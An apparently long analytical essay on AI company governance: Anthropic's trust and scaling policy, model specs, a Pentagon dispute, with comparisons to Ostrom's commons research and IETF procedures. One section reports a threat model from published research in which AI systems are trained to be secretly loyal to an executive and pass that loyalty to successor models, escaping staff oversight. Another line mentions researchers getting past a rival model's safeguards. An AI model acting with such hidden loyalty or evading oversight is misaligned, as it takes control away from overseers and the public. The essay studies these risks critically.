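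Trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) says the Trust can stop company decisions, but the Trust's clearest way to do so is through the directors it picks. Before the offering, Anthropic had to warn the Trust about certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The warning presumably gave trustees time to raise the matter with their directors.

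The existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote, for one-year terms that can be renewed indefinitely. Their latest choice was Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, as Kahn (2026) reported in October in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. Before appointing someone, the trustees must notify the board's nominating committee, whose members include Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. This gives management a chance to talk the trustees out of a candidate, but it doesn't give the committee a vote.

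It is harder to say who can amend the Trust. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) described what the Trust's designers called a failsafe, which let a supermajority of stockholders change the Trust without the trustees' consent. In October 2026, loops could find no such override in the company's certificate of incorporation and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. After the S-1 came out, Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) interpreted it as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust.

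If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's management and staff can together remove the power of the Trust that supervises them. At OpenAI in 2023, management and staff agreed and got their way without any such right. Anthropic has in effect given its employees a formal vote on some of the questions that OpenAI's employees settled by threatening to resign. The vote is easier for outsiders to see than the threat was, and it doesn't require anyone to risk a job. It also makes the Trust weakest when a confident, well-liked leadership is wrong.

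The arrangement will change again once most of the founders have left. Their special share will disappear and the board will divide into three groups with three-year terms, so shareholders will be able to replace only some of the directors in any one year. Whoever controls the board at that point will be harder to remove than if all the directors faced election every year.

### Rewriting the Responsible Scaling Policy

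The Responsible Scaling Policy is Anthropic's written rule on what safeguards it needs before it builds or releases more capable models. In the first version, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause training or delay deployment whenever it became able to build stronger models before it had the safety measures the policy required for them. Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0, adopted in February 2026. It now separates what it will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it moved many of the stricter safeguards into its recommendations for the industry. It also promised regular risk reports and a public roadmap of safety goals, and it grades its own progress toward those goals. Its main argument for the change was that if careful developers stop alone, the least careful ones will set the pace.

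Under the amendment rule then in force, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, proposed changes. The board approved them after consulting the Trust. The Trust could therefore give an opinion on version 3.0 but could not refuse it, except through the directors it had appointed, who were not yet a majority in February. Employees could report breaches of the policy through an internal channel, but this was no help to those who objected to a change in the policy itself. People outside the company had no procedure at all.

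An earlier, smaller revision shows how a company can benefit from controlling the text of its own rules. In May 2025, about a week before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter security standard, the company narrowed that standard to exclude theft of the model by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic may have had good engineering reasons for the change, but the timing meant that it met the standard partly by narrowing it.

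Critics could at least compare the old and new texts, which they couldn't have done with an unwritten promise. Anthropic also has a reasonable defense of version 3.0. If it was never going to stop while its rivals carried on, the 2023 pledge was only a rule-in-form, and the new text is closer to the rule the company would follow in practice. But some customers, employees and officials had presumably relied on the pledge, and none of them had a say in withdrawing it.

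### Whose instructions a model follows

OpenAI and Anthropic also publish documents on how a model should act when instructions conflict. Each company trains its models to follow its own document, with imperfect results.

In the December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the highest rules are "root" rules, which come only from the Model Spec and which no message can override. System-level rules come second, and OpenAI can adjust them through messages it attaches to a conversation. Instructions from developers who build products on the model rank third, followed by instructions from users. Guidelines come last and are defaults that OpenAI, developers and users can change.

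An OpenAI engineer who types a request into a finished model is therefore supposed to have no more power to override a root rule than a customer has. But the company can rewrite the rule and train the next model on the new version. It has invited outside opinion on the text, and in August 2025 it published the results of asking about 1,000 people how models should behave. OpenAI changed some passages in response, but it decided which suggestions to accept.

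The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution gives the most trust to Anthropic, then to "operators" (businesses that build products on Claude), and then to users. The order isn't strict. Anthropic wants Claude to refuse seriously unethical requests, even from Anthropic, and it set some absolute limits, including a ban on helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society. Claude may openly decline to take part, but it should not lie to the people overseeing it, sabotage their work or resist retraining.

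Anthropic's constitution for Claude gives the company's official decision-making processes the final say when people with authority over Claude disagree about safety. Anthropic justifies this by its legal responsibility for Claude, not by any claim to special wisdom. A senior executive who bypasses the official processes is therefore not entitled to Claude's obedience. In this respect, the constitution ranks formal authority inside Anthropic above informal authority. Outsiders can't easily check how this works, because the constitution doesn't say who takes part in the processes. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models, but some of the company's specialized models don't fully fit it.

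Both documents leave long-term authority with the developer, because it writes the text and controls the training. But they limit individuals, including the developer's own staff, who want a finished model to do something the published rules forbid. The strength of this limit depends on how many people it takes to change the rules or train a model that departs from them.

### When the workforce is made of AI systems

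OpenAI could not easily have been run against its staff's wishes in 2023, when about 700 employees signed a letter threatening to quit. Even dictators depend on soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could remove this kind of dependence. A chief executive whose engineers were AI systems trained to obey him would not face such a threat from them.

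They describe how this could happen without anyone planning a coup. A leading company builds an AI system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want ethical limits as well, but management persuades the company that these would hurt productivity. The system will then follow unethical but legal instructions, which might include making the next generation of models secretly loyal to the chief executive. That generation could pass the loyalty on to its successors, and a military could eventually buy one of them. Executives might also demand unmonitored access to the strongest models on grounds of productivity or security, and employees would find it hard to refuse, even though no charter gives a chief executive a right to such access or to secretly loyal models.

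The scenario assumes AI far more capable than the systems that existed when it was published in April 2025, but the gap in the rules was already there. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, found that governance of the AI systems that developers use internally "appears absent". They reviewed more than 20 legal texts and concluded that in most of them the word "deploy" could cover internal use, but only under some interpretations. They proposed written policies on who may use an internal model and for what, and a dedicated board to oversee those decisions.

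Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to include rules against helping with coups in their model specifications and their contracts with governments. The rules would require AI systems to follow the law, and systems that do AI research to refuse to insert secret loyalties or get around security. Independent groups would test whether models obeyed these rules, and each company's security would have to hold against its own senior executives. For governments, they propose that official AI should not serve partisan interests, that armed forces should buy AI from several providers, and that no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup.

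Such rules would be difficult to write. A military AI system might have to follow both the law and the head of state, and the two could conflict in a crisis when courts and officials disagree about what the law is. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar acknowledge this problem and see no obvious way to specify the right behavior in ambiguous cases.

A more basic objection is that the people these rules are meant to bind would also write them. A chief executive who wanted a loyal AI workforce could approve a new model specification, or keep the published one and train a different model for internal use. The three authors concede that a powerful leader could remove many of their safeguards. They reply that no leader acting alone could remove government oversight or technically enforced terms of service, and that leaders have reason to agree to limits now, while none of them knows which of them will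 end up ahead.

The reply about oversight works where somebody else controls the safeguard, but AI companies control their own model specifications. As for agreeing early, Anthropic did so with its Responsible Scaling Policy, then withdrew the policy's central promise within two and a half years. A self-written rule still has some value while people do part of the work. Anyone who wants to break it must either change a public text or ask colleagues to violate it, and those colleagues then know that something is wrong and can point to the rule. As AI systems take over more of the training and monitoring, fewer colleagues would be able to notice.

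### The Pentagon dispute

Governments also write most of the rules for their own use of AI, and Anthropic tried to add some by contract. It supplied Claude to the Pentagon and sought assurances that the military would not use the model for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose and refused the restrictions. After talks failed in February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, which shuts a supplier out of defense work. The label is intended for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage or spy on military systems.

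The government had a serious argument that a contract with these exceptions would have given Anthropic, an unelected private company, a recognized say over military operations that Congress and the courts are supposed to supervise. But lawful use is a loose limit where the executive writes the rules. The main American policy on autonomous weapons, for example, is a Pentagon directive, which the Pentagon can revise. The government could also have rejected Anthropic's terms by buying from another company, without finding that Anthropic was a security risk.

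The Pentagon based its designation of Anthropic on two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, and the rulings conflict. In August a federal court in California ruled that the designation under one statute was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other statute. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk.

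That reasoning would apply to almost any developer that trains and updates a model after selling it, whatever the terms of its contract. Even with contractual limits, the company would still have had this technical control over Claude. But the Pentagon would have known in advance which uses the company objected to, and a court could have enforced or struck down the clauses.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, The Next Web reported. The September ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. A court had therefore ruled that the government punished Anthropic unlawfully under one statute, but the designation under the other statute remained in force.

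## How communities keep unwritten rules, and what outside codification does to them

Anthropic and the Pentagon each wanted the other to accept terms it had not written. Elinor Ostrom, an American political scientist, studied groups that set their own terms. Her best-known book, *Governing the Commons* (1990), compares villages, fishing harbors and irrigation systems that depend on a common-pool resource. Such a resource is hard to fence off, and whatever one person takes is no longer available to others.

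Ostrom found groups that had kept a shared resource productive, in some cases for more than five centuries, without dividing it into private plots or handing it to the state. Many economists had concluded that one or the other was necessary because users would otherwise ruin the resource. They reasoned that a herder who adds a cow to a shared meadow gets all the milk, while all the users share the loss of grass, so each herder keeps adding cows. Ostrom also found groups that failed, and she wanted to know what made the difference.

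### Sharing water in Valencia

On May 29, 1435, 84 farmers who took water from two canals near Valencia, Spain, met in a monastery and approved written regulations. These covered who had a right to water, how to share it in good years and bad, who maintained the canals, how to elect officials, and what fines rule-breakers would pay. Much of this was already custom, and some of the region's water rules were older than the Christian reconquest of the city in 1238.

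A right to water came with the land, in proportion to its area. When water was low, as it usually was, the canals took turns, and so did the farmers along each canal, from head to tail. A farmer opened his gate when the water arrived and took as much as his crops needed, with no time limit, provided he didn't waste any. If he wasn't ready, he had to wait for the next round. In a severe drought the crops in most need came first, and officials increasingly decided how long each gate stayed open.

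The next farmer in line had good reason to stand nearby and watch. Guards also patrolled the canals. They worked for the syndic, an elected official who had to farm land on the same canal and could lose his job if he distributed the water unfairly.

Surviving account books from Castellón, which had a similar system, record 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486. Guards started about two-thirds of the cases and farmers the rest. Ostrom estimates that about 1,000 irrigators each had some 25 chances a year to steal water. Roughly 200 thefts were recorded, a rate of 0.8 percent. The guards must have missed some, but even four times that rate would be low where stolen water could save a harvest. The fines were tiny, often a few pennies, and seem to have varied with the offense and what the offender could afford. Two-thirds of the people fined in a given year didn't appear in the book again.

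Disputes went to the Tribunal de las Aguas, a water court that has met for centuries on Thursdays outside a door of Valencia's cathedral. Many people watched the hearings, but no lawyers took part. A presiding officer questioned the people involved, and the syndics of the other canals decided the case on the spot under the rules of the canal concerned. The court recorded its decisions but not its proceedings, so an outsider could not have learned from the records why someone had won.

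Valencia's farmers governed themselves partly through written rules. So did the Swiss village of Törbel, whose residents signed articles of association in 1483 to regulate their shared pastures and forests. A Törbel regulation of 1517 barred any citizen from sending more cows to the summer pasture than he could feed through the winter. The official who enforced it kept half of each fine. In Alanya, on the Turkish coast, fishers draw lots each September for the fishing spots on a written list, then move one spot along every day so that everybody gets a turn at the best ones. Breaches are rare, and the fishers settle them at the local coffeehouse.

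The successes and failures Ostrom studied are therefore easier to tell apart by asking whether the people who live under a rule made it and can change it. Whether the rule is written down doesn't distinguish them very well.

### Eight principles and how well they hold up

Ostrom drew eight "design principles" from her long-lived cases. She called the list speculative and didn't claim that every principle was necessary. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, tested it against 91 later studies. They took 77 cases of communities managing a resource from the more detailed studies. For each case, they coded whether each principle was present and, where the case's author was clear about the outcome, whether it was a success or a failure. They also split three of the principles in two. The table is calculated from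 their counts, and the totals differ because few cases had information on everything.

| Principle | Successes that had it | Failures that had it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1a. Clear limits on who may use the resource | 31 of 33 | 8 of 30 |
| 1b. Clear boundaries around the resource itself | 22 of 26 | 9 of 16 |
| 2a. Rules on use that fit local conditions | 20 of 20 | 5 of 10 |
| 2b. Benefits in proportion to what users contribute | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
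| 3. Most people affected by the rules can take part in changing them | 20 of 26 | 7 of 23 |
| 4a. Monitors check the resource and its users | 32 of 35 | 10 of 28 |
| 4b. The monitors are users, or answer to them | 27 of 29 | 1 of 9 |
| 5. Graduated sanctions, which depend on the seriousness and context of the offense | 13 of 17 | 7 of 19 |
| 6. Quick and cheap ways to resolve conflicts | 26 of 28 | 8 of 14 |
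| 7. Outside authorities don't challenge the users' right to make their own rules | 28 of 31 | 13 of 20 |
| 8. In larger systems, small units sit inside larger ones | 27 of 31 | 13 of 20 |

Every principle was more common among the successes. The gaps were widest for fair shares and accountable monitors, though both are based on few failures. The gap for outside recognition was much narrower. Thirteen of the 20 failures had it, so being left alone by the government is not enough for success.

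These are correlations, and some of the causation may run in the opposite direction. Cox and colleagues mention a study of 95 forest communities in India in which forests with guards were in worse condition, apparently because villagers hired guards once their forest was in trouble. The coding also followed each author's judgment, and 60 of the 91 studies explicitly set out to evaluate Ostrom's principles, so some authors may have been biased toward finding support for them.

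### Why it matters who makes the rule

Users who can change a rule can correct it when it stops working. Alanya's fishers adjusted their map of fishing spots by trial and error for more than a decade, so that a net in one spot wouldn't block the fish heading for the next. Ostrom argues that government officials could not have drawn that map without sending staff to fish there for a long time.

Ostrom points out that it is easy to agree to a rule beforehand and harder to follow it later, when one would gain by breaking it. In her explanation, people commit to obeying as long as most others do. Each person therefore needs evidence of whether the others are obeying, which a farmer gets just by waiting beside the canal for his turn to take water.

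This also helps explain the small fines. A few pennies won't deter a farmer whose crop is dying, but being caught shows him that the guards catch people, which reassures him that his neighbors aren't cheating. A heavy fine on somebody in real difficulty could make him resent the system. Heavier penalties are for repeat offenders, and some Japanese villages could even banish them.

A guard in the Japanese village of Hirano came upon thirty people, including the heads of leading households, cutting poles on a mountain that was still closed. They needed the poles to save their vegetable crops and thought the headman had set the opening date too late. The village fined them, but let them pay the fine as a donation to the local school. The rule survived, and the headman presumably learned that his date was wrong. An outside official who saw only thirty violations and imposed the correct penalty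 could easily have done more damage than the villagers did.

### When the government writes the rules

Ostrom takes one case from Anthony Davis's study of a Nova Scotia fishing village he calls Port Lameron Harbour. It had 99 fishers and no formal rules of its own. By custom, they divided the nearby waters into zones for different kinds of gear, because nets, traps and lines get in one another's way. When a man from a neighboring harbor laid his gear across a local fisher's line, the local fisher complained over the radio. Others listening joined in, with an implied threat to cut the gear loose, and the man apologized.

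Canada's federal fisheries department treated the entire eastern coast as open to anyone and drew up one set of regulations for all of it. Fishers suspected that licensing was a first step toward reducing their numbers, so they took out licenses they didn't need. In Newfoundland the number of registered fishers rose from 15,351 in 1974 to 35,080 in 1980, when by one estimate only 11,197 people were fishing. When officials froze the number of herring-net licenses without notice and threatened to confiscate unlicensed nets, protests along the coast made them back down.

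Newfoundland's own authorities had earlier written the rules that fishing communities had worked out into the provincial regulations, more or less unchanged. Outsiders could then read the rules, and local fishers could cite them. The federal government also wrote down rules, but it did not start from the ones in use, and it replaced a working system with one that its own officers could not properly enforce.

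Nepal's government nationalized village forests to protect them. Villagers who had limited their own cutting believed they had lost control of the forests and began to overuse them on a large scale. In 1978 the government started encouraging the return of forest land to villages, and forest cover began to recover. Ostrom reports that nationalization had similar results in Thailand, Niger and India. Population growth and timber prices may have contributed to the overuse in any of these countries, but the timing in Nepal makes nationalization hard to dismiss as a cause.

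Officials make this mistake partly because unwritten rules are hard to see. Ostrom warns that analysts who find no government enforcement often assume there is no enforcement at all. Unwritten rules are therefore risky for a community, since a ministry can abolish them without noticing. Alanya's fishers protect themselves by depositing their signed list with the mayor and the local police every year. The police don't enforce the list, but it gives officials a record that the harbor has rules.

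### Experiments with talk, fines and outside rules

Experiments can separate the effect of a rule from the character of the people who live under it more easily than case studies can, because the experimenter decides which groups get which rules. In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) had players divide tokens between a safe investment and a shared one that paid less per token as the group put more into it. In some groups, players could talk, either once or repeatedly. In others, they could not talk but could pay to fine one another. In a third set, they talked once and then had repeated chances to impose fines.

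Letting players talk reduced overuse and raised the group's earnings, as Ostrom (2009) later summarized in her Nobel Prize lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*. Standard game theory predicts that talk will change nothing, because nobody can enforce a promise. Fines without talk helped much less, because groups used up much of what they gained in paying for the fines. Groups that discussed a joint plan and chose their own system of fines did best. The sessions were short and the stakes small, so they can't show that such agreements last, but the ranking of the results matches what Ostrom saw in the field.

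*Local Environment Control and Institutional Crowding-out* (Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis, 2000) reports a different experiment, which tested rules from outside. Villagers in rural Colombia decided how much time to spend gathering firewood from a shared forest, and some groups then faced a weakly enforced outside limit. The limit clearly did not leave them better off, although standard theory predicted that even weak enforcement would. People had balanced their own interests with the group's before the regulation, but their choices became more selfish under it.

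Economists call this crowding out. One plausible explanation is that the limit led people to think about their odds of getting caught, which were low, instead of what they owed their neighbors. The result is a reason to be wary of weak enforcement in particular. A strictly enforced limit might well have worked, though enforcing one in a real forest would require paying inspectors.

In Nepal, farmers run some irrigation systems and a government agency runs others, which allows a comparison on a larger scale. According to Ostrom's lecture, large studies of these systems challenge the presumption that governments always manage them better than users do. The farmers' systems tended to deliver water more reliably to the fields at the far end of the canal, often with cruder dams and channels. However, the systems were not assigned at random, and the agency may have taken on the harder sites.

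Outsiders can also help without taking over. Farmers in Sri Lanka's Gal Oya irrigation project distrusted one another and the irrigation officials. Outside organizers helped them form small groups along each channel. Larger groups grew out of these, and officials began to take the farmers' proposals seriously. Ostrom still classed the arrangement as fragile, because the farmers had no guaranteed rights and new engineers could have ignored them again.

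### What Ostrom's cases leave out

Ostrom derived her principles from systems that had already survived, so the fact that those systems fit them proves little. The failed cases in her book are a better test, and none of them had more than three of the eight principles. But there were only a handful of failed cases, and she wrote that the origins of the oldest systems are "lost in time". We can't know how many medieval water agreements collapsed within a decade and left no records.

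Self-governing villages can also be ruled by their richest members. Thessfeld, McGinnis and Cole (2024), in *Dangers of Commonism, or Ostrom vs. the Commonizers*, object to writers who cite Ostrom as proof that commons are naturally equal and democratic. They note that by the early modern period an urban oligarchy controlled irrigation throughout Valencia. Evidence of truly egalitarian commons comes only from very small ones, such as kibbutzim. Cox and colleagues report a related complaint from researchers who found villages where everybody formally had a say but powerful locals or outside bureaucrats made the decisions.

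Even well-run commons protect their members against everyone else. Törbel's 1483 articles denied outsiders who bought land in the village any right to the shared pastures, and the existing landholders decided whether to admit newcomers. Excluding outsiders may have been essential to the pastures' survival, but it also entrenched the families already there.

Scale is another limit. The groups Ostrom studied had about 50 to 15,000 people, each within a single country. Larger systems can work by nesting, as in Valencia, where each canal ran its own affairs and the syndics met to coordinate. But nesting needs small units at the bottom where people can watch each other.

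In *Norm Typology and the Study of Commons*, Conway points out that Ostrom did not analyze how the effects of legal rules differ from those of other rules. This is probably the most important gap in her work for understanding how writing rules down affects authority. Her evidence is strong on who should make a rule but weaker on whether they should then turn it into law.

### Testing the fit with AI

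Commons theory fits some parts of AI quite well. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) applies the eight principles to five resources that people can hold in common: data, computing power, models, knowledge (including tests of AI systems) and energy. Copying a dataset doesn't use it up, but cleaning, documenting and hosting it takes labor, so a group that shares one has to decide who does the work. Existing examples include data cooperatives owned by their members, like credit unions, and the BigScience project, which trained openly licensed language models on a publicly funded supercomputer.

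People who run such projects could use the principles almost as they stand. Ruhaak, Bloom and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Framework for Applying Ostrom's Principles to Data Commons Governance*, adapt each one for groups that share data. They ask, for example, that a group decide in advance which conflicts it will settle itself and which it will take to court. Garrido-Merchán shows that these projects exist and can be classified, but they are too new to show whether Ostrom's principles predict which of them will last. Openly released models also have a weakness that Törbel's pasture did not, because the group can't take a downloaded model back from somebody who breaks the rules.

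The companies that build frontier models are a harder case. The resource they share is closer to public safety than to a meadow, and one company can damage it by releasing a dangerous model while keeping the revenue. Several conditions determine whether these companies could govern themselves as Valencia's farmers did.

The six companies that signed the September accord could easily meet in one room, but they would find it much harder to keep others out. Garrido-Merchán notes that only a handful of firms and states have the computing clusters needed to train frontier models. This limits entry for now, but the signatories have no right to stop a seventh company from building its own cluster. Anthropic cited less careful rivals when it dropped its promise to pause. In Ostrom's terms, its commitment depended on others making the same one, and they had not.

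**Mutual monitoring.** Companies do examine each other's products. Amazon's researchers, for example, found the way past Fable 5's safeguards in June. But a company can't see a rival's training run or a model the rival uses only internally, whereas a farmer on the canal could see the water itself. Each company therefore has to guess whether the others are keeping their word, which makes Ostrom's conditional commitments hard to sustain.

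The same few developers deal with one another and the same officials over every new model, so they have reason to protect their reputations. But the farmers who shared a canal expected their children to depend on it too. Ostrom observes that when users care little about the future, sharing a resource becomes more like a game played once, in which everyone does best by taking as much as possible. A developer that expects one company to pull permanently ahead within a few years is in roughly that situation.

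Gentle first penalties work when one offense does little harm. Ostrom describes an exception in the Japanese village of Shiwa, where a single broken dike during a drought could have ruined many farmers. Rather than rely on small fines, the villagers had every adult man patrol the dikes and watch the others each night until the emergency was over. Late paperwork on a safety test might deserve a warning, but releasing a model that can attack hospital computers is closer to breaking a dike.

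The analogy fails most seriously on harm to outsiders. A Valencian farmer who voted for lax rules put his own crop at risk, but if AI companies agree on lax testing, many of the losses will fall on people who never joined the agreement. Ostrom deliberately limited her book to cases where users could badly hurt one another but could not do major harm to outsiders.

This changes how several of the principles apply. Ostrom wanted most people affected by a rule to have a part in changing it, and in her cases those people were the users. For frontier models they include a large part of the public, whose only representative in the September accord was the president who signed it. The fishers of Port Lameron needed outside recognition to protect them from a government that could overrule them at any time, but recognizing the largest AI companies' right to regulate themselves would protect some of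 the most powerful organizations in the field from the people they might harm.

Even the advice about monitors, which has some of the best support in Cox and colleagues' review, needs care when applied to AI. Valencia's guards answered to farmers, who wanted strict guards because they lost water whenever somebody stole it. An auditor whom an AI company chooses and pays also answers to a user of the shared resource, but the company may well prefer a lenient auditor.

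## The IETF: written procedure around unwritten judgment

Unlike Valencia's farmers, who could watch one another from the canal bank, participants in the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) live all over the world, and many work for competing companies. Yet they have governed themselves for decades. They write technical standards for the internet, such as the format that lets an email carry an attachment and the encryption that protects a connection to a bank. Their written rules explain in some detail who picks the leaders and how to appeal a decision, but leave the technical decisions almost entirely to judgment.

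IETF standards are voluntary, but companies mostly follow them because a browser with its own private form of encryption couldn't open a secure connection to anyone else's server. *The Role of Institutions in the Design of Communication Technologies* describes the standards as initiated and driven by implementers, which also helps adoption. The paper reports that IETF participants quickly recognized that third-party cookies, which let an advertiser follow someone from site to site, were bad for privacy. But implementers had already introduced cookies outside the IETF, and browser makers were free to keep them.

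### One proposal, from draft to appeal

Suppose an engineer designs a new protocol for sending live video. She writes it up as an Internet-Draft. *HTTP Cookies* explains that anyone may submit one. She then takes the draft to a working group, which has two or three chairs and works mostly on a public mailing list. The IETF has no formal members, so people join the group by subscribing to the list and posting. If the chairs find enough support for the draft, the group adopts it, and the engineer then needs the group's agreement to change it.

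After some months of revision, the chairs issue a "last call" for objections and decide whether the group has reached rough consensus. If they think it has, the draft goes to the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), whose area directors each oversee a field such as security. The IESG holds another last call, open to the whole IETF, and then decides whether to publish. The published document gets a number in a series called Requests for Comments (RFCs). Nobody can alter an RFC once it is published, but a later one can replace it.

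*The Internet Standards Process* (RFC 2026, Bradner 1996) sets out the rules for appeals. Someone who thinks the chairs got it wrong must raise the matter with them first, and can then appeal to the area directors, the IESG as a whole, and finally the Internet Architecture Board (IAB), a separate group of senior engineers. The IAB can annul an IESG decision and restore the situation that existed before it, but according to the IAB's *Appeals* page it can't make the IESG's decision itself. BTW Media's *RFC 2026 and the rights of an objector* describes the result as a right to have a material issue considered, but not a right to agreement or endless reconsideration.

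### Answering objections instead of counting them

At an IETF meeting in July 1992, the computer scientist David Clark summed up the group's beliefs: "We reject: kings, presidents and voting. We believe in: rough consensus and running code." Participants still quote the line, but by 2014 many of them had started to treat rough consensus as a large majority. In *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (RFC 7282), Resnick (2014) argues that this is a mistake, and that a chair should find rough consensus when the group has properly considered every technical objection and has either fixed the problem or given a good reason for not fixing it.

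In Resnick's example, 100 people respond to a last call by saying that a protocol is ready. Five others object that it will congest the network because it has no way to slow down when traffic is heavy. Nobody answers them. The protocol would win a vote with 95 percent, but there is no rough consensus because the group has ignored an open issue. If somebody then showed that the protocol can't cause congestion, the chair could declare rough consensus even if all five still objected.

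Resnick also gives an example of how five people can have rough consensus against a hundred. Five of six experts settle on a well-understood algorithm over the protests of the sixth, who prefers a more elegant design. The sixth recruits 100 supporters, mostly colleagues from the same company, to post in favor of that design. The chair asks each supporter for new information, and none replies. Because anyone can join the mailing list, a company could win any vote by signing up its sales department.

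This is also why people at IETF meetings sometimes hum. A chair who wants to gauge opinion asks each side to hum in turn, then uses the result to decide which objections to discuss first. A show of hands would also work, but newcomers might think the number of hands matters. Resnick warns that even a hum can mislead, since the wording and order of the questions can change how many people hum.

The drawback is that much depends on the chair, who must use technical judgment to decide whether an answer is good enough. Resnick admits that an appeals body would find the five-against-a-hundred case "incredibly difficult" to sort out. In Kaplow's terms, rough consensus is a standard, and the chair supplies most of its content after the argument.

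Even describing this custom caused an argument. A reviewer of an earlier version of RFC 7282 complained in *Review of: draft-resnick-on-consensus-05* (2013) that Resnick was changing IETF practice while claiming to clarify it. The reviewer had a point, because the 1994 working group rules told chairs that the "dominant view" should generally prevail, while Resnick openly disagrees that percentages can determine consensus. The 1998 rules add that 51 percent is not rough consensus and that 99 percent is better than rough, but leave the wide range in between undecided. RFC 7282 didn't replace either text, because the IETF published it for information only. A chair can therefore cite IETF documents for two rather different ideas of consensus.

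### The revolt of 1992

Clark was speaking during a fight over who ran the internet's standards. In 1991, engineers had begun to worry that the internet would run out of addresses. The IESG drew up a plan for studying possible changes to the Internet Protocol, the standard that gives each machine its address, and sent the plan to the IAB, which then had the final say on standards. In June 1992 the IAB replied that it was also interested in ideas from CLNP, a protocol from a rival family of standards.

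In *The Process for Organization of Internet Standards Working Group (POISED)*, Crocker (1993) writes that many participants concluded the IAB had bypassed them and chosen a successor protocol, while most or all of the IAB's members thought they had only given advice. Crocker chaired the group that dealt with the aftermath, and he says the account reflects his own perception. Both sides could have been sincere, since advice from people who have the last word is hard to tell apart from a decision. Crocker partly blames the community's growth. When it was small, IAB members were in close touch with the technical groups, much as Jon Postel could look after the internet's root zone on personal trust. By 1992, two or three layers of organization separated the IAB from those groups.

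The IAB had also just acquired a written charter. The trustees of the Internet Society, a new nonprofit, accepted it that same June, and it transferred the existing board's members to the new board. A few weeks later, participants challenged the authority of these members, who now had formal seats but had not been chosen by the wider community.

The July meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts, made clear that the choice of protocol was still open. The Internet Society's president, Vint Cerf, then asked for a working group on procedures, which produced about 20 megabytes of email. Crocker and Carl Malamud proposed replacing both the IAB and the IESG. In November the IAB's chair, Lyman Chapin, and several colleagues proposed a less drastic change that would have the IESG take over every decision on standards, including the final one. The IAB finished the items already in its queue within a couple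 of weeks and handed over the rest.

Participants also wanted a say in choosing both bodies. The IETF had no members, so it had no list of voters for an election. They settled on a committee of seven volunteers, drawn by lot if more than seven came forward. Anyone who had attended two IETF meetings could volunteer. The committee would choose members for two-year terms, with half the seats on each body filled each year, and another body would ratify its choices.

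The reformers added a way to remove people between selections. An ombudsman would try to resolve a complaint once every other route had failed. If the complaint was still unresolved after a cooling-off period, a second randomly chosen committee could remove the person by a two-thirds vote. The Internet Society's trustees temporarily approved the selection process in December 1992, about six months after the dispute began.

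### How the lottery works now

*IAB, IESG, IETF Trust, and IETF LLC Selection, Confirmation, and Recall Process* (RFC 8713; Kucherawy, Hinden and Livingood, 2020) now sets the nominating committee's voting membership at ten volunteers. The committee still reviews about half the seats on the IESG and the IAB each year. The IAB's sitting members can reject its choices for the IESG, and the Internet Society's trustees can reject its choices for the IAB.

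RFC 3797, which Donald Eastlake wrote in 2004, describes how to run the draw so that participants don't have to trust the person running it. The committee's chair publishes a numbered list of eligible volunteers and announces which future public events, such as particular lottery drawings, will supply the random numbers. When the results come in, the chair feeds them into a published formula that picks positions on the list. Anyone can repeat the calculation and should get the same ten names. The chair has to publish the list before the results are known, because a chair who already knew them could add or remove a volunteer to change who was picked.

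Even a fair draw tends to give more committee seats to a company that supplies more of the volunteers. If 30 of 100 volunteers worked for one company, ten draws would pick three of them on average. The IETF therefore allows no more than two committee members with the same main employer. The rules do less to limit long-serving leaders. IESG and IAB members have no term limit, and Kucherawy and colleagues describe the committee's job as choosing either the incumbent or a "superior candidate", which puts the burden on the challenger. The committee's deliberations are confidential, so outsiders can verify how its members were selected but not why they kept someone in office.

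Participation in a neighboring organization, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), suggests how far large firms can dominate a standards body. *Who shapes Web standards* (2025) measured that participation with the Gini index, which is 0 when every organization sends the same number of people and close to 1 when one organization sends nearly everyone. The index was 0.68 in chartered groups and 0.44 in other groups. One suggested explanation is that the W3C's membership fee selects for larger organizations and those keener to influence its standards. The IETF charges no membership fee, so its index could well be lower, although anyone who spends years on a protocol usually needs an employer willing to pay for the time. Head counts also leave out the influence that comes from writing, editing and chairing, a limitation acknowledged in the study.

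### The fight over post-quantum encryption

The hardest recent test of these procedures began in April 2025 in the working group for Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind secure web connections. Quantum computers may one day break the older methods that two machines use to agree on a secret key. ML-KEM, a newer method standardized by the US government, should resist such attacks. Many connections already combine ML-KEM with an older method. The disputed draft, *ML-KEM Post-Quantum Key Agreement for TLS 1.3* (Connolly, 2026), lets machines use ML-KEM alone.

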